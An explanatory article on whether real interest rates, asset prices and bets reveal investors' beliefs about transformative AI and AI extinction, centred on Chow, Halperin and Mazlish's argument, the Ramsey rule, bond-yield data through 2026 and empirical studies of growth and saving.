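# Whether interest rates, markets and bets can reveal beliefs about AI extinction

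## What prices and bets can say about beliefs

Researchers disagree about whether artificial intelligence could cause human extinction, and about how soon it might transform the economy. Most of the evidence on what people believe comes from asking them. A smaller body of work, mostly by economists and forecasters, uses interest rates, share prices and wagers instead, on the assumption that people who expect the world to end or to become vastly richer should save, borrow and bet differently from people who expect neither. In the best-known example, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued in 2023 that long-term interest rates were too low for investors to be expecting either an AI boom or AI extinction. The best-known reply is that nobody would be alive to collect the winnings from a bet on extinction.

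Both sides use the term *transformative AI* to mean AI that changes the economy on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution. Such AI is *aligned* if it serves human aims, and *unaligned* if it does not and may kill everyone. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023), the academic version of the argument, defines each case precisely so that it can be modelled. In the paper, aligned transformative AI makes world GDP grow by more than 30% a year, and unaligned AI causes human extinction. The 30% figure is a rough benchmark, not a forecast. An economy growing at that rate doubles in under three years, compared with about 35 years at 2%.

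These definitions leave out many outcomes, such as AI that raises growth to 8%, or AI that takes control away from people without killing them. These omissions matter for any comparison with surveys. Chow and colleagues cite a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers in which the median respondent gave a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Most of the difficulty in this subject arises because money is useless to the dead, whereas people who have lost control of the future may still have some use for it.

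### Why anyone would prefer a price to a stated probability

A researcher who states a probability of 10% loses nothing if 1% or 40% would have been closer to what they really think. Small changes in a question can also produce different answers. In another survey that Chow and colleagues describe, the median AI researcher expected human-level machine intelligence before 2050 and the median economist expected it after 2070, but the results were sensitive to the wording.

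People with money at stake can lose it by answering carelessly, so they have a reason to think harder or stay out. Market prices also reflect the views of people who would never fill in a survey. Chow and colleagues describe asset prices as, crudely, an average of investors' views weighted by wealth, and give two examples of how well markets can work. After the Challenger space shuttle exploded, share prices appeared to reflect which firm was responsible before any definitive information was public. In 1954, after hydrogen bomb tests were announced, shares in lithium producers rose 461% while shares in producers of other candidate metals stayed flat. The economist Armen Alchian, then at the RAND research institute, wrote a paper inferring from this that the bomb used lithium, and his superiors suppressed it.

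These are success stories chosen to make a point. In both cases, an investor who guessed right could also expect to sell at a profit and spend the money in a world that had changed little.

Sceptics often apply the same reasoning when they ask people who expect AI to kill everyone what they have bet on it. The blog Strange Loop Canon, which credits the economist Tyler Cowen with an earlier version of the question, records two common answers. Some people say they bought shares in the chipmaker Nvidia and got rich, and others say there is no way to bet on such a thing. Buying Nvidia shares does show a belief that AI will be important, but someone who thought AI was perfectly safe could make the same purchase.

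A stake doesn't guarantee sincerity, either. People bet for fun, for publicity or to offset some other risk, and a person who turns down a bet may be short of cash or distrust the other party. Stakes are meant to make insincerity expensive, which helps only if they are large enough for the bettor to notice.

A further argument applies to market prices. The *efficient market hypothesis* is the claim that prices already reflect public information, so nobody can expect to beat the market systematically. Traders who think a security is too cheap buy it, which pushes the price up until it no longer looks cheap. If the hypothesis holds for AI, the price of every bond and share already reflects everything public about the technology, including the warnings, and anyone who thinks investors have overlooked this information is claiming to know better than people who trade for a living.

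Chow and colleagues stress that a price is "almost certainly wrong"; the hypothesis is only that nobody knows in which direction. The hypothesis is also very hard to test, for a reason they credit to the economist Eugene Fama. Showing that a price is mistaken requires a theory of the correct price, so any test of the market is also a test of the theory. Suppose a model implies that investors who took AI seriously would demand an interest rate of 6%, and the actual rate is 2%. Investors may have considered AI and dismissed it, they may not have thought about it, or the model may be wrong about how such a belief affects interest rates.

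### Bonds, yields and real interest rates

A bond is a tradable loan. The borrower, often a government, promises to pay a fixed amount of interest each year (the *coupon*) and to repay the original sum on a set date (the *maturity*). Investors can sell the bond to each other before then, so its price changes from day to day while the promised payments stay the same. The *yield* is the annual return to someone who buys the bond at today's price and holds it to maturity.

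A bond's price and yield move in opposite directions. The SEC's *Investor Bulletin*, a guide from the US markets regulator, gives the example of a ten-year government bond that costs $1,000 and has a 3% coupon, so it pays $30 a year. A year later, new bonds pay 4%, so the old bond's price drops to about $925. A buyer at that price gets $30 a year plus a $75 gain when the government repays the full $1,000 at maturity, which together give a yield of 4%. If new bonds had paid 2% instead, the old bond's price would have risen to about $1,082. The longer a bond has left to run, the more its price generally reacts to changes in interest rates, which is why arguments about the distant future concentrate on bonds of 30 years or more.

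An investor who earns 4% while prices rise by 3% is only about 1% better off. That 1% is the *real interest rate*, the return on lending after inflation. It is hard to calculate for a long loan, since nobody knows what inflation will be over the next 30 years. Inflation-linked bonds avoid this problem. In the US version, Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities (TIPS), the principal, which is the sum the government owes, rises and falls with consumer prices. In an example from CME Group, an exchange operator, inflation of 10% raises a principal of $1,000 to $1,100, and the yearly interest at a 2% coupon from $20 to $22. Because the payments keep pace with prices, the bond's yield is already a real interest rate.

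Chow and colleagues prefer these yields to estimates that subtract a guess about inflation from an ordinary yield, though they concede the measure is imperfect. Some inflation-linked bonds are harder to sell than ordinary ones, and investors may want extra return for the risk of holding them. The record is also short, since the official 30-year real-yield series starts only in February 2010, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Daily Treasury Rates* (2026).

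The US 30-year real yield has risen a good deal since the 2023 argument. It was below zero in March 2022 and 1.6% at the end of that year. In April 2026 it was 2.66%, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 30-Year Constant Maturity* (2026), and by 23 November it was 3.19%, according to *US-Anleihen* (2026), a report on the German financial site aktiencheck.de.

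### Why a price is not a probability

If everyone agrees that an event has a 10% chance, a ticket that pays $1 if it happens and nothing otherwise should sell for 10 cents, provided that a dollar is worth as much to people after the event as it is today. Homeowners, for example, willingly pay more for insurance than their expected loss because money is worth more to them after a fire than before one. Anyone who inferred the chance of a fire directly from the premium would therefore overestimate it.

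Leaving aside impatience and the interest that the buyer gives up while waiting, the price of the ticket is

*price = p × m*

where *p* is the probability of the event and *m* is what an extra dollar is worth if it happens, compared with an extra dollar now. Economists call *m* the *stochastic discount factor*. A common assumption, logarithmic utility, is that an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone who consumes twice as much. On that assumption a ticket on an event with a 10% chance would have these prices:

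| If the event happens, people are | Worth of an extra dollar (*m*) | Price of the $1 ticket |
|---|---|---|
| half as rich as today | 2 | 20 cents |
| as rich as today | 1 | 10 cents |
| twice as rich | 0.5 | 5 cents |
| ten times as rich | 0.1 | 1 cent |
| all dead | 0 | nothing |

The probability is the same in every row, but an observer of markets has to work backwards from the price to the probability. A ticket price of 5 cents could mean a 5% chance of an event that leaves people about as rich as they are now, a 10% chance of one that doubles their wealth, or a 50% chance of one that makes them ten times as rich. To work out which is right, the observer has to get *m* from somewhere else, normally from a model. Even a model doesn't help in the last row, because a ticket on extinction is worth nothing whether the probability is 1% or 99%.

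Chow and colleagues write that the probabilities that enter interest rates are also "reweighted by their marginal utility", meaning the worth of an extra dollar. The price of a government bond therefore depends on how likely people think each future in which the government pays is, and on how much they would want the money in that future. Beliefs about AI could thus affect the price of a bond that has nothing to do with AI. *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025) explains that people who expect to be much richer later have less use for extra money then than now, so interest rates have to rise before they will lend.

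### Three conditions for revealing a belief

The price of a bond, a share or a bet can reveal what people believe about an event if three conditions hold. Somebody must be able to profit from being right, the profit must be worth having when it arrives, and an observer must be able to separate the effect of the belief from the other causes of the price. All three hold well enough for an election or a harvest, but each is harder to meet for extinction.

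To profit from being right, a person needs someone to take the other side, an outcome both can recognise, and a way of getting paid. Strange Loop Canon adds that the bettor has to stay solvent, since a position that would eventually pay off can bankrupt its owner first. The blog imagines a wealthy pessimist asking a bank to design an "AI Collapse Linked Note", but the note would still need a trigger that comes before the collapse and a bank that survives to pay. Nobody can settle a bet after extinction, so the pessimist can only hope for *repricing*, in which other investors come to share the fear early enough for the pessimist to sell to them at a profit. Chow and colleagues accept that this fails if an unaligned AI kills everyone overnight, before the market can correct.

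A bet on extinction may not be worth winning even if it pays out beforehand. If a contract paid a million dollars one hour before extinction, nobody would have much reason to buy it, so its price would contain little information about extinction. The value of the winnings depends on how long the winner has to use them and whether they can buy anything the winner wants, including a lower chance of catastrophe. Great abundance also weakens the incentive to bet, though it does not remove it.

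Prices have other causes, which make it hard to infer beliefs from them even when nobody is thinking about extinction. Over 2022 the US 30-year real yield rose by two percentage points, from −0.4% to 1.6%. On the theory of Chow and colleagues, growing expectations of AI should raise yields, yet they thought inflation, the war in Ukraine and tighter monetary policy were much more plausible causes. In November 2026 the ten-year real yield rose from 2.66% to 2.91% within four trading days, and another aktiencheck.de report, also headed *US-Anleihen* (2026), attributed this to investors expecting the US central bank to raise rates. The direction of AI's effect on interest rates is also disputed. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) reproduces the abstract of a paper by Caleb Maresca of New York University, in whose model AI raises growth from 2% to 11% while the risk-free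 interest rate falls to near zero. Analysts cannot settle such disputes about extinction by looking at earlier cases, because there are none. Lesser disasters are a poor substitute, since people who expect to survive a disaster have a reason to save for it.

Each of the instruments people have tried eases some of these problems but worsens others. The government bond market is enormous, with about $17 trillion of US Treasury debt in private hands when Chow and colleagues wrote, but many things besides AI move bond yields. Many things also move the prices of other assets, such as shares and land, and a chipmaker's high share price can reflect only the hope of aligned AI. In a *prepaid doom bet*, the optimist pays first and the pessimist repays a larger sum if the world still exists at the deadline, so the pessimist has money to spend before then. A *proxy bet* replaces extinction with something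 both sides would live to see, such as very fast growth or a change in policy, and is informative only to the extent that this event is linked to extinction. Prediction markets and forecasting contests cover extinction directly and publish a probability, but some use play money, and Chow and colleagues argue that the logic of market efficiency does not apply to those.

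## The 2023 argument from low real interest rates

Chow and two colleagues first set out their argument in January 2023, in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where many people take AI extinction seriously. Forecasters at the time mostly studied the technology itself, for example by projecting the growth of computing power. Chow and colleagues instead took an "outside view", which required no opinion about AI research. Halperin has since said that the work grew out of debates with friends in San Francisco who expected AI to bring either enormous prosperity or everyone's death soon. In the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), a podcast transcript, he explained that interest rates suit that debate because expecting either future pushes them up, whereas shares would be worthless after extinction and might gain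 from prosperity.

The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Aligned transformative AI would make the economy grow extremely fast.
2. Unaligned AI would kill everyone.
3. People who expect either of these within the life of a loan have less reason to save, so real interest rates on such loans would be high.
4. Real interest rates on loans of 30 to 50 years are low.
5. Investors as a whole therefore do not think transformative AI of either kind is likely in the next 30 to 50 years.

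The conclusion is about investors' beliefs, and drawing one about AI itself takes a further step. If investors are good at using public information, transformative AI is probably a long way off. If they are not, interest rates are too low, and anyone who knows better can profit by betting that rates will rise or by borrowing while loans are cheap. Chow and colleagues lean towards trusting the market. They call the argument the best outside-view evidence on AI timelines, but say forecasters should consider other models too.

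The first two premises are close to true by definition, given the argument's definitions of aligned and unaligned AI. Anyone can check the fourth, so the third needs the most defence. It rests on the Ramsey rule, a standard formula in macroeconomics.

### The Ramsey rule

*r = ρ + σg*

In this formula, *r* is the real interest rate over some period and *g* is the growth rate of consumption over that period. Time discounting, *ρ* (rho), is how much less people care about the future than the present, and *σ* (sigma) measures how strongly they prefer steady consumption to having little in some years and plenty in others.

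Time discounting combines impatience with the risk of death. Suppose a lender is slightly impatient and wants $101 next year in return for $100 today. If the lender then learns that there is a 10% chance of everybody being dead by next year, $101 is no longer enough, because the repayment would be useless if everybody were dead. To be as well off as before, the lender needs about $112 if people survive, so the interest rate rises from 1% to 12%. For small risks, each percentage point of annual extinction risk adds about one percentage point to the rate.

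The second term, *σg*, is the effect of expected growth on interest rates. A *σ* of 1 corresponds to the logarithmic utility used in the ticket prices above. With that value, someone who expects to consume 2% more next year values a dollar next year about 2% less than a dollar now, so they want about 2% extra interest to lend. With a *σ* of 2, they would want about 4%. With a *σ* of zero, people wouldn't mind when they consumed, so growth would have no effect on interest rates.

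Expectations about the future can change interest rates. If everyone expects to be rich in ten years, everyone would like to borrow now and repay out of their future wealth. But each borrower needs a lender, so the interest rate has to rise until enough people are willing to put off their spending. Rates also rise if everyone expects to be dead in ten years, because people then want to spend now rather than save money they will have no use for later.

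Chow and colleagues set *ρ* at 1% and *σ* at 1. The real interest rate is then 1 + 2 = 3% with growth of 2%, and 1 + 30 = 31% with growth of 30%. Real rates in the data they examined had never gone above 5%.

The value of *σ* is uncertain. In the academic draft of November 2023, Chow and colleagues write the rule with the inverse of *σ*, which they say economists usually put between 0.2 and 2. That puts *σ* between 0.5 and 5, so growth of 30% would imply a real rate between 16% and 151%. The top of that range is absurd, but even the bottom is three times the highest rate in their data.

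The rate on a 30-year bond reflects average expected growth over all 30 years, which dilutes the effect of a late jump. If people were certain that growth would stay at 2% for 25 years and then jump to 30% for the last five, the 30-year rate would be about 7%. The speed of the transition matters less. According to Chow and colleagues, the rate depends on whether consumption becomes high before the bond matures, however it gets there.

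They also consider whether only a few people might get rich, leaving everyone else with a reason to save, which would hold the interest rate down. They reply that the few would have most of the money, so their wish to spend early would affect the interest rate most, and that growth of 30% a year could not happen without benefits reaching the wider economy. Inequality might even push rates higher. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, models a world in which each household's share of AI labour depends on its wealth when the technology arrives, and finds substantially higher interest rates beforehand. In the same economist's 2026 model, mentioned above, rates fall to near zero, so the results depend heavily on who gains from AI and how.

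### A model with uncertain timelines

The 31% figure assumes that everyone is certain of explosive growth and that it starts at once. To allow for doubt, Chow and colleagues use the Euler equation, the more general formula behind the Ramsey rule. It compares what a lender gives up with what the lender expects to get back:

*u′(C₀) = β × s × (1 + r) × E[u′(C₁)]*

The left side is the value of an extra dollar today, when consumption is *C₀*. The right side is the value today of the 1 + *r* dollars the lender gets back next year. The value of each of those dollars depends on next year's consumption, *C₁*, which nobody knows yet, so *E* is the average over the possibilities. The lender scales the result down for impatience (*β*) and for the chance of being alive (*s*). If the right side were smaller than the left, people would stop lending until *r* rose.

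The model needs probabilities, and Chow and colleagues took most of them from published forecasts:

- Each year there is some chance that transformative AI arrives: 2% until 2030, 3% through 2036 and 4% through 2052. These figures smooth a 2022 forecast by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, who estimated how much computation the human brain performs and projected when computers would match it. Her median date was 2040.
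- If it arrives, there is a 15% chance that it is unaligned and humanity dies out. This was the median estimate of the FTX Future Fund, a philanthropic fund.
- If it is aligned, the economy grows by 30% a year from then on.
- Until it arrives, the economy grows by 1.8% a year.

The values of *ρ* and *σ* are again 1% and 1.

The result is easy to reproduce roughly by hand, using a bond that pays $1 in 30 years and assuming first that transformative AI is impossible. With 1.8% annual growth, people will be about 1.7 times as rich in 30 years, so a dollar will be worth 59% as much to them as it is today. People also discount the future by 1% a year out of impatience, which lowers the bond's present value to 43 cents. Buying the bond at that price earns 2.8% a year, which is the model's real interest rate without AI.

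The probability that 30 years pass without transformative AI is 37%, so those futures add 16 cents to the bond's value (37% of 43 cents). Futures with aligned AI add only about two cents, mostly from cases where it arrives in the last decade or so and people are not yet enormously rich when the bond matures. Futures with extinction add nothing. The bond is therefore worth about 18 cents, and a buyer at that price earns 5.9% a year if it pays out, which is the figure Chow and colleagues report.

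Most of the bond's value thus comes from futures in which transformative AI has not arrived by the time the bond matures. That is why the share of unaligned AI has little effect on the rate, which only moves from 5.8% to 6.3% as the share goes from zero to 100%, and why timelines have a large one:

| Chance of transformative AI | Rise in the 30-year real rate (percentage points) | Resulting rate |
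|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2.8% |
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 | 3.3% |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 | 3.9% |
| 45% by 2043 (Cotra) | about 3 | 5.9% |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 | 9.3% |
| 50% by 2027 | 13.0 | 15.8% |

The last two rows are the "ten-year" and "five-year" timelines, which a fair number of people in the AI industry held in 2023. Chow and colleagues also added a chance that the economy stops growing, since fear of stagnation would give people a reason to save. Even with a 20% chance of stagnation by 2053, which they think is too high, Cotra's timeline raised the 30-year rate by 2.1 points.

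They concluded that investors were "decisively rejecting" transformative AI within ten years and did not expect it as early as Cotra did. The model gives much weaker grounds for ruling out smaller probabilities. A 10% chance by 2043 raises the real rate by half a percentage point, a quarter of the change in the US 30-year real yield during 2022.

### Market rates and the model's error

US 10-year and 30-year real yields both ended 2022 at 1.6%, and the 30-year yield averaged 0.7% over the year. Chow and colleagues found even lower rates elsewhere. In autumn 2021 the British government sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at a real yield of −2.4%, so buyers accepted a loss of purchasing power every year for 50 years. Austria had a 100-year bond yielding less than 3% before adjusting for inflation.

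These numbers are far below the 5.9% that Cotra's timeline implies, but they are also below the 2.8% that the model gives if transformative AI is impossible. Because the model's rate for the United States is 1.2 points too high even when it assumes no transformative AI, there is reason to question what it implies about AI.

Chow and colleagues answer that simple versions of the model are known to give rates that are too high, and that adding other influences would lower them. Their main example is precautionary saving, the extra money people put aside in case things go badly. They therefore rely on the difference between the two model rates instead of their level. They reason that, whatever is keeping the actual rate low, Cotra's timeline should raise it by about three points, from 1.6% to roughly 4.7%.

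The academic draft gives some theoretical support for this. Chow and colleagues use a benchmark model from the economist Iván Werning in which households face risks to their own income that they cannot insure against. These risks lower the interest rate by a fixed amount, but an extra point of growth still raises it by as much as it would without them. The result holds only if the risks to individual incomes do not rise and fall with the economy as a whole. If people thought AI would make their own jobs less secure, they would save more, and the reduction in the interest rate would change along with the forecast instead of staying fixed.

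The model's error of 1.2 percentage points is also slightly larger than the effect on interest rates of a 20% chance of transformative AI by 2043, the Future Fund's median estimate. An investor who agreed with that estimate and one who thought transformative AI impossible would want rates about a point apart, and the model cannot predict rates that precisely.

The British bond is a harder case. With *ρ* at 1% and *σ* at 1, a yield of −2.4% implies that investors expected consumption to shrink by 3.4% a year for 50 years, to less than a fifth of its starting level. Presumably nobody expected that, so something else was keeping the yield more than five points below the model's no-AI rate. An effect of that size could hide quite strong beliefs about AI, but it could not easily hide a belief in the five-year timeline, which implies a rise of 13 points.

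### From forum post to academic paper

Others soon used the same reasoning. An appendix to *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (June 2023) lists high interest rates as a sign of both good and bad transformative AI, and infers that investors expect neither. It adds that rates might rise because companies need huge sums to build AI and everything it makes possible, a reason the original argument had largely left out, as well as because households save less.

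In November 2023 Chow and colleagues published a preliminary academic version, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*. They had claimed in the original post that "every mainstream economic model" gives the same result, and in the draft they examine how far that is true across the main families of models. In the simplest family, one representative household stands in for the whole economy. Another has many households with uninsurable risks, and a third has overlapping generations, in which the young save for an old age they may not reach. In all of them a higher risk of death raises the real interest rate. Faster growth generally raises it too, by an amount that depends on how much people want to smooth consumption.

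The draft also contains exceptions that weaken the claim about aligned AI. If people cared only about how much they consumed compared with their neighbours, growth that enriched everyone equally would not make them value an extra dollar any less, and interest rates would not rise. The same could happen if AI kept producing new goods that people wanted enough to value extra money as much as before. News that raises average growth but also makes the future more uncertain might even lower rates. Chow and colleagues point out that the first two exceptions do not apply to extinction, because dead people cannot compare their consumption with their neighbours' or buy new goods.

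Another addition is a distinction between the short and the long run. When a central bank raises interest rates, the economy slows for a while because prices and wages take time to adjust, so high real rates go with low growth. Over decades prices and wages do adjust, and the authors expect high real rates to go with high growth. They therefore use bonds of ten years or more and ignore the rates that central banks set from month to month.

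The draft relies much more on evidence than the post did, including survey forecasts from 89 countries. Its outline has no section for the model based on Cotra's timeline, and moves from theory to data and then to the prices of shares, land and commodities. This makes the argument easier to defend but less specific. Readers can't use a general result that rates should rise a lot to work out whether a rate of 1.6% implies a 5% or a 15% chance of transformative AI.

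By January 2025 the paper was called *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*, the title given in Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025). The latest version dates from June 2026, according to *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, updated July 2026), a study of bond yields first circulated in 2025 as *Pricing Transformative AI*. Andrews and Farboodi say the June version's central claim is that faster growth and a greater risk of extinction both raise real interest rates. They also report that it has an appendix on models in which growing expectations of AI could leave real yields flat or even lower them. The appendix covers consumers who do not look ahead, as well as the two exceptions about neighbours and new goods.

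### Real rates and AI forecasts in 2026

The fourth premise was easier to defend in 2023 than it is now. By November 2026, the 30-year real yield had reached 3.19% and the 10-year real yield had reached 2.91%.

How much this matters for AI depends on the starting point. The 30-year yield has risen 1.6 points since the end of 2022, which in the 2023 model corresponds to a 20% to 45% chance of transformative AI by 2043. But the yield is only 0.4 points above the model's no-AI rate of 2.8%, which corresponds to a chance of less than 10%. Chow and colleagues argued for looking at changes at a time when the market rate was below the model's. That method now gives the higher estimate, but only if nothing except AI has moved yields since 2022, which hardly anyone believes.

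Halperin does not think the rise in real interest rates shows that investors expect transformative AI. In an interview recorded on 31 March 2026, he put the 30-year real rate at 2.75% and acknowledged that this was the highest in 20 or 25 years. He said the rate had risen three to four points since the pandemic, probably because of monetary policy and the fight against inflation. He considered it still within the normal historical range and far below what it would be if investors believed "what the people in San Francisco believe". He did think that AI companies were probably already pushing rates up by borrowing to build data centres, and mentioned a Meta bond issue of about $27 billion.

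He was also more specific than the 2023 post about what interest rates can rule out. Growth of 30% a year, or even 10%, would raise rates unmistakably, and he saw no sign that investors expected this in the next five or ten years, and maybe not in the next 20. Growth of 5% would be "astounding" by American standards, but he said it would be hard to detect from interest rates. That is because, under the Ramsey rule with *σ* at 1, going from 2% to 5% growth adds three points to the real rate, and rates have moved by about that much since 2020 for reasons that Halperin thinks had little to do with AI. According to the Mercatus Center transcript, he still considers a rapid acceleration quite possible in the long run, and an AI boom like the dot-com years of the late 1990s plausible before then.

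Other economists have tried to separate the lasting part of the increase from the temporary part by estimating the *natural rate*, or r\*, the short-term real interest rate that would prevail once temporary disturbances had passed. In *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) report that many US estimates have risen by roughly one percentage point since 2020. Rising government debt and AI are the most popular explanations, but the two economists found that news about neither could account for much of the increase, which they call a puzzle. Some policymakers do attribute part of the rise to AI. Christensen and Rudebusch quote a 2026 speech by the Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr, who had raised his estimate of r\* "modestly because of higher productivity". A modest rise is consistent with AI being a useful technology, but is far from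 31%.

Forecasters have become much more confident that human-level AI is coming than bond yields would suggest. Andrews and Farboodi report that Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, has put the probability of human-level machine intelligence before 2040 above 95% since autumn 2023. If human-level AI meant either 30% growth or extinction, that forecast would be more extreme than the 50% chance within five years in the table above, and the 2023 model would put the 30-year real rate above 15%. Either the forecasters or investors are wrong, or both groups expect human-level AI to change the economy much less than the definition of transformative AI requires.

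Metaculus has a question closer to that definition, on when world output will first grow by more than 30% in a year. Only 144 people had forecast on it by June 2026, compared with more than 1,900 on the site's main question about general AI, so it is a weak guide to what people expect. Economists have mostly expected smaller increases. In a 2023 survey by the Centre for Macroeconomics, cited by Chow and colleagues, 64% of the European economists who answered thought AI would raise global growth to between 4% and 6% over the next decade, though many of them added that they expected less. The other 36% expected no change. Halperin says growth of 4% to 6% would be hard to see in interest rates.

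## Evidence that expected growth or early death raises interest rates

The Ramsey rule implies that people save less, and so push interest rates up, when they expect to be much richer or to die. Economists can test the prediction about growth against history, because growth has varied between countries and decades. The prediction about death is harder to test, because nobody has a reliable measure of how the risk of extinction has changed over time.

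### Real yields and later growth

Chow and colleagues started with four countries that have long records of inflation-linked bonds. They plotted the real yield at the end of each year against average GDP growth over the following 10, 15 or 20 years. The data begin in 1985 for the UK, 1991 for Canada, 1995 for Australia and 1999 for the US, and run to 2022.

Higher yields tended to come before faster growth. Chow and colleagues fitted a straight line to the data and used it to forecast growth from ten-year real yields at the end of 2022. The US yield of 1.6% gave a forecast of 2.6% growth a year, and the British yield of −0.2% gave 0.7%. They warn that forecasting this way takes the results "far too seriously". The slope of the line is close to what the Ramsey rule predicts when *σ* is 1, with about one extra point of growth for each extra point of yield. The level fits the rule less well,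 because with *ρ* at 1% the rule puts growth one point below the yield, while the line puts it about one point above.

These graphs also contain much less information than the number of dots suggests. At the ten-year horizon, the US has 14 dots, but consecutive dots share nine of their ten years, and the whole period contains only two non-overlapping decades. At the 20-year horizon, the US has four dots, all covering nearly the same years. Adding countries helps only a little, because their economies tend to boom and slump together. Yields and growth also change slowly, and two slow-moving series that both happen to fall will look related even if neither affects the other. Over the same period, populations aged and retirements lengthened, which could have lowered yields on their own.

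Chow and colleagues acknowledge these problems and did no formal tests on the graphs. They add that growth of 30% would probably far outweigh every other influence on yields.

To get a longer record, Chow and colleagues also compared ordinary bond yields with growth before adjusting for inflation, in 39 countries from 1954 onwards. The relationship was again strong, but inflation raises both numbers, so the same pattern could appear even if real growth had no effect on real rates. They consider this comparison much weaker evidence.

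### Survey forecasts from 89 countries

The Ramsey rule uses expected growth, which may differ from actual growth. For their academic draft, Chow and colleagues therefore used surveys in which professional forecasters predicted growth and inflation over the next ten years. The surveys cover 89 countries and about 30 years.

They measured real rates using inflation-linked bonds for 14 countries. For the larger group, they subtracted forecasters' expected inflation from the yield on an ordinary ten-year bond. In both cases they subtracted an estimate of the risk that the government would default, based where possible on the price of insurance against default. They then calculated how much higher the real rate was when expected growth was one percentage point higher. The ranges in the table cover results for GDP and for consumption.

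| What they compared | Inflation-linked bonds | Ordinary bonds minus expected inflation |
|---|---|---|
| Levels of growth and rates | 0.60–0.65 | 0.19 |
| Changes between one survey and the next | 0.50–0.99 | 0.23–0.42 |
| Changes over two years | 0.41–0.44 | 0.28–0.33 |
| Changes over five years | 0.40–0.63 | 0.82–0.89 |

Every estimate is positive, and nearly all are statistically significant at the 5% level. Chow and colleagues trust the changes more than the levels, because a constant error in measuring a country's real rate cancels out when they compare two dates. The estimates based on changes average 0.53.

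This supports the direction of the Ramsey rule but suggests a smaller effect than in the 2023 model. With *σ* at 0.53, a jump in growth from 2% to 30% would raise the real rate by about 15 percentage points instead of 28, which would still be obvious. A rise from 2% to 5% would add only about 1.6 points, which other causes could easily hide.

Expected growth also leaves most of the variation in real interest rates unexplained. It explains about a quarter of the variation in the level of inflation-linked yields, only 1% in the larger sample, and never more than 10% of the variation in changes in rates. Chow and colleagues accept that much else must affect real rates.

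Applying these estimates to transformative AI, which would raise growth by 28 percentage points, means extrapolating far beyond the data. To avoid outliers, Chow and colleagues dropped observations in which expected growth changed by more than half a percentage point between surveys, although they say the results keep the same sign without this step.

The surveys also don't show whether investors demand higher rates because they expect growth or whether something else raises both. Chow and colleagues planned to test this using patent announcements, which could change growth expectations for reasons unrelated to interest rates, but that part was marked "In progress" in the November 2023 draft. In the abstract of the December 2024 version, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates*, they claim that higher growth expectations "do indeed cause" higher long-term real rates.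 Andrews and Farboodi describe the evidence in the June 2026 version more cautiously, as a positive correlation.

### Why other economists find a weak or negative link

But according to Andrews and Farboodi, several earlier studies found a modest or negative relationship between growth and real rates: Hansen and Seshadri (2013), Hamilton and colleagues (2016), Borio and colleagues (2017), Lunsford and West (2019) and Rogoff and colleagues (2024). Andrews and Farboodi note that these studies used shorter-term interest rates, other estimates of inflation, or both.

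Chow and colleagues object that researchers often estimate expected inflation from past inflation, as Lunsford and West did. In September 2023, US prices had risen 3.7% over the previous year, but professional forecasters expected 2.7% over the next. A lender earning 5% would appear to have a real return of 1.3% using past inflation and 2.3% using the forecast. This one-point difference is about as large as the effect of two extra points of growth in the survey data.

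The horizon matters because growth slows temporarily after a central bank raises rates. Comparing one-year rates with growth over the next year may mostly capture this slowdown, while comparisons using ten-year yields are less affected.

Default risk may also distort the evidence from very old bonds. Real rates calculated from historical government bonds rise sharply during the Napoleonic wars, and Chow and colleagues suspect that lenders were worried about default. If governments became safer borrowers over the following centuries, yields would have fallen for that reason while the industrial revolution was raising growth. Yields and growth would then appear to move in opposite directions even if the Ramsey rule were correct.

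This explanation is reasonable, but nobody has shown that it accounts for the whole pattern. Klement's *another look at the long term trend* describes a study of real rates over several centuries in which higher growth tended to coincide with lower rates, and a formal analysis found no long-term link between the two. The period includes the industrial revolution, one of the two precedents used to define transformative AI. Inflation-linked bonds did not exist then, so the cleaner data that Chow and colleagues prefer cover only a few decades of ordinary growth.

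*Does Slower Growth Imply Lower Interest Rates?*, published by the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, reports that private forecasters had lowered their expectations for long-run growth without changing their long-run projections for the real short-term rate. Past inflation and temporary slowdowns can't easily explain this, because both projections concern the distant future. However, forecasters don't have to lend at the rates they predict.

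Expected growth may be only one of many influences on interest rates. In *Are Low Rates Here to Stay*, Rachel and Smith tried to explain a fall of 4.5 percentage points in real rates and could account for about four of them. They thought slower expected growth might have contributed recently, but gave more weight to changes in saving and investment. Ageing populations and rising inequality increased saving, for example, while cheaper machinery meant that companies needed to borrow less. Anyone inferring growth expectations from today's yields has to estimate these other influences too.

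### How people behave when they expect to die early

Chow and colleagues rely mainly on studies of individuals for evidence about the effect of expecting an early death. Baranov and Kohler (2018) studied the arrival of a new AIDS therapy in Malawi. The drugs reached some places earlier than others, so the researchers could compare people whose life expectancy had risen with people still waiting for treatment. The therapy led people to save more and to spend more on education. Some of this may have been due to better health rather than the expectation of a longer life, since people who recover can also work and earn more.

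Ciancio and colleagues (2020) avoided that difficulty with an experiment, also in Malawi, that changed only what people believed. They gave accurate information to people who were too pessimistic about how long they would live. Those people then invested more in farming and livestock.

Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey (2013) studied people with the gene for Huntington's disease, an inherited illness that reduces life expectancy to around 60. Those who learned earlier that they carried the gene were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college than those who learned later. Heimer, Myrseth and Schoenle (2019) found that people in the United States who were pessimistic about their own survival saved a smaller share of their income, after allowing for wealth, background, attitudes to risk and cognitive ability.

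Jayachandran and Lleras-Muney (2009) studied a change that came closer to affecting a whole population, a sudden fall in deaths in childbirth in Sri Lanka between 1946 and 1953. Years of education rose by 3% for every extra year of life expectancy.

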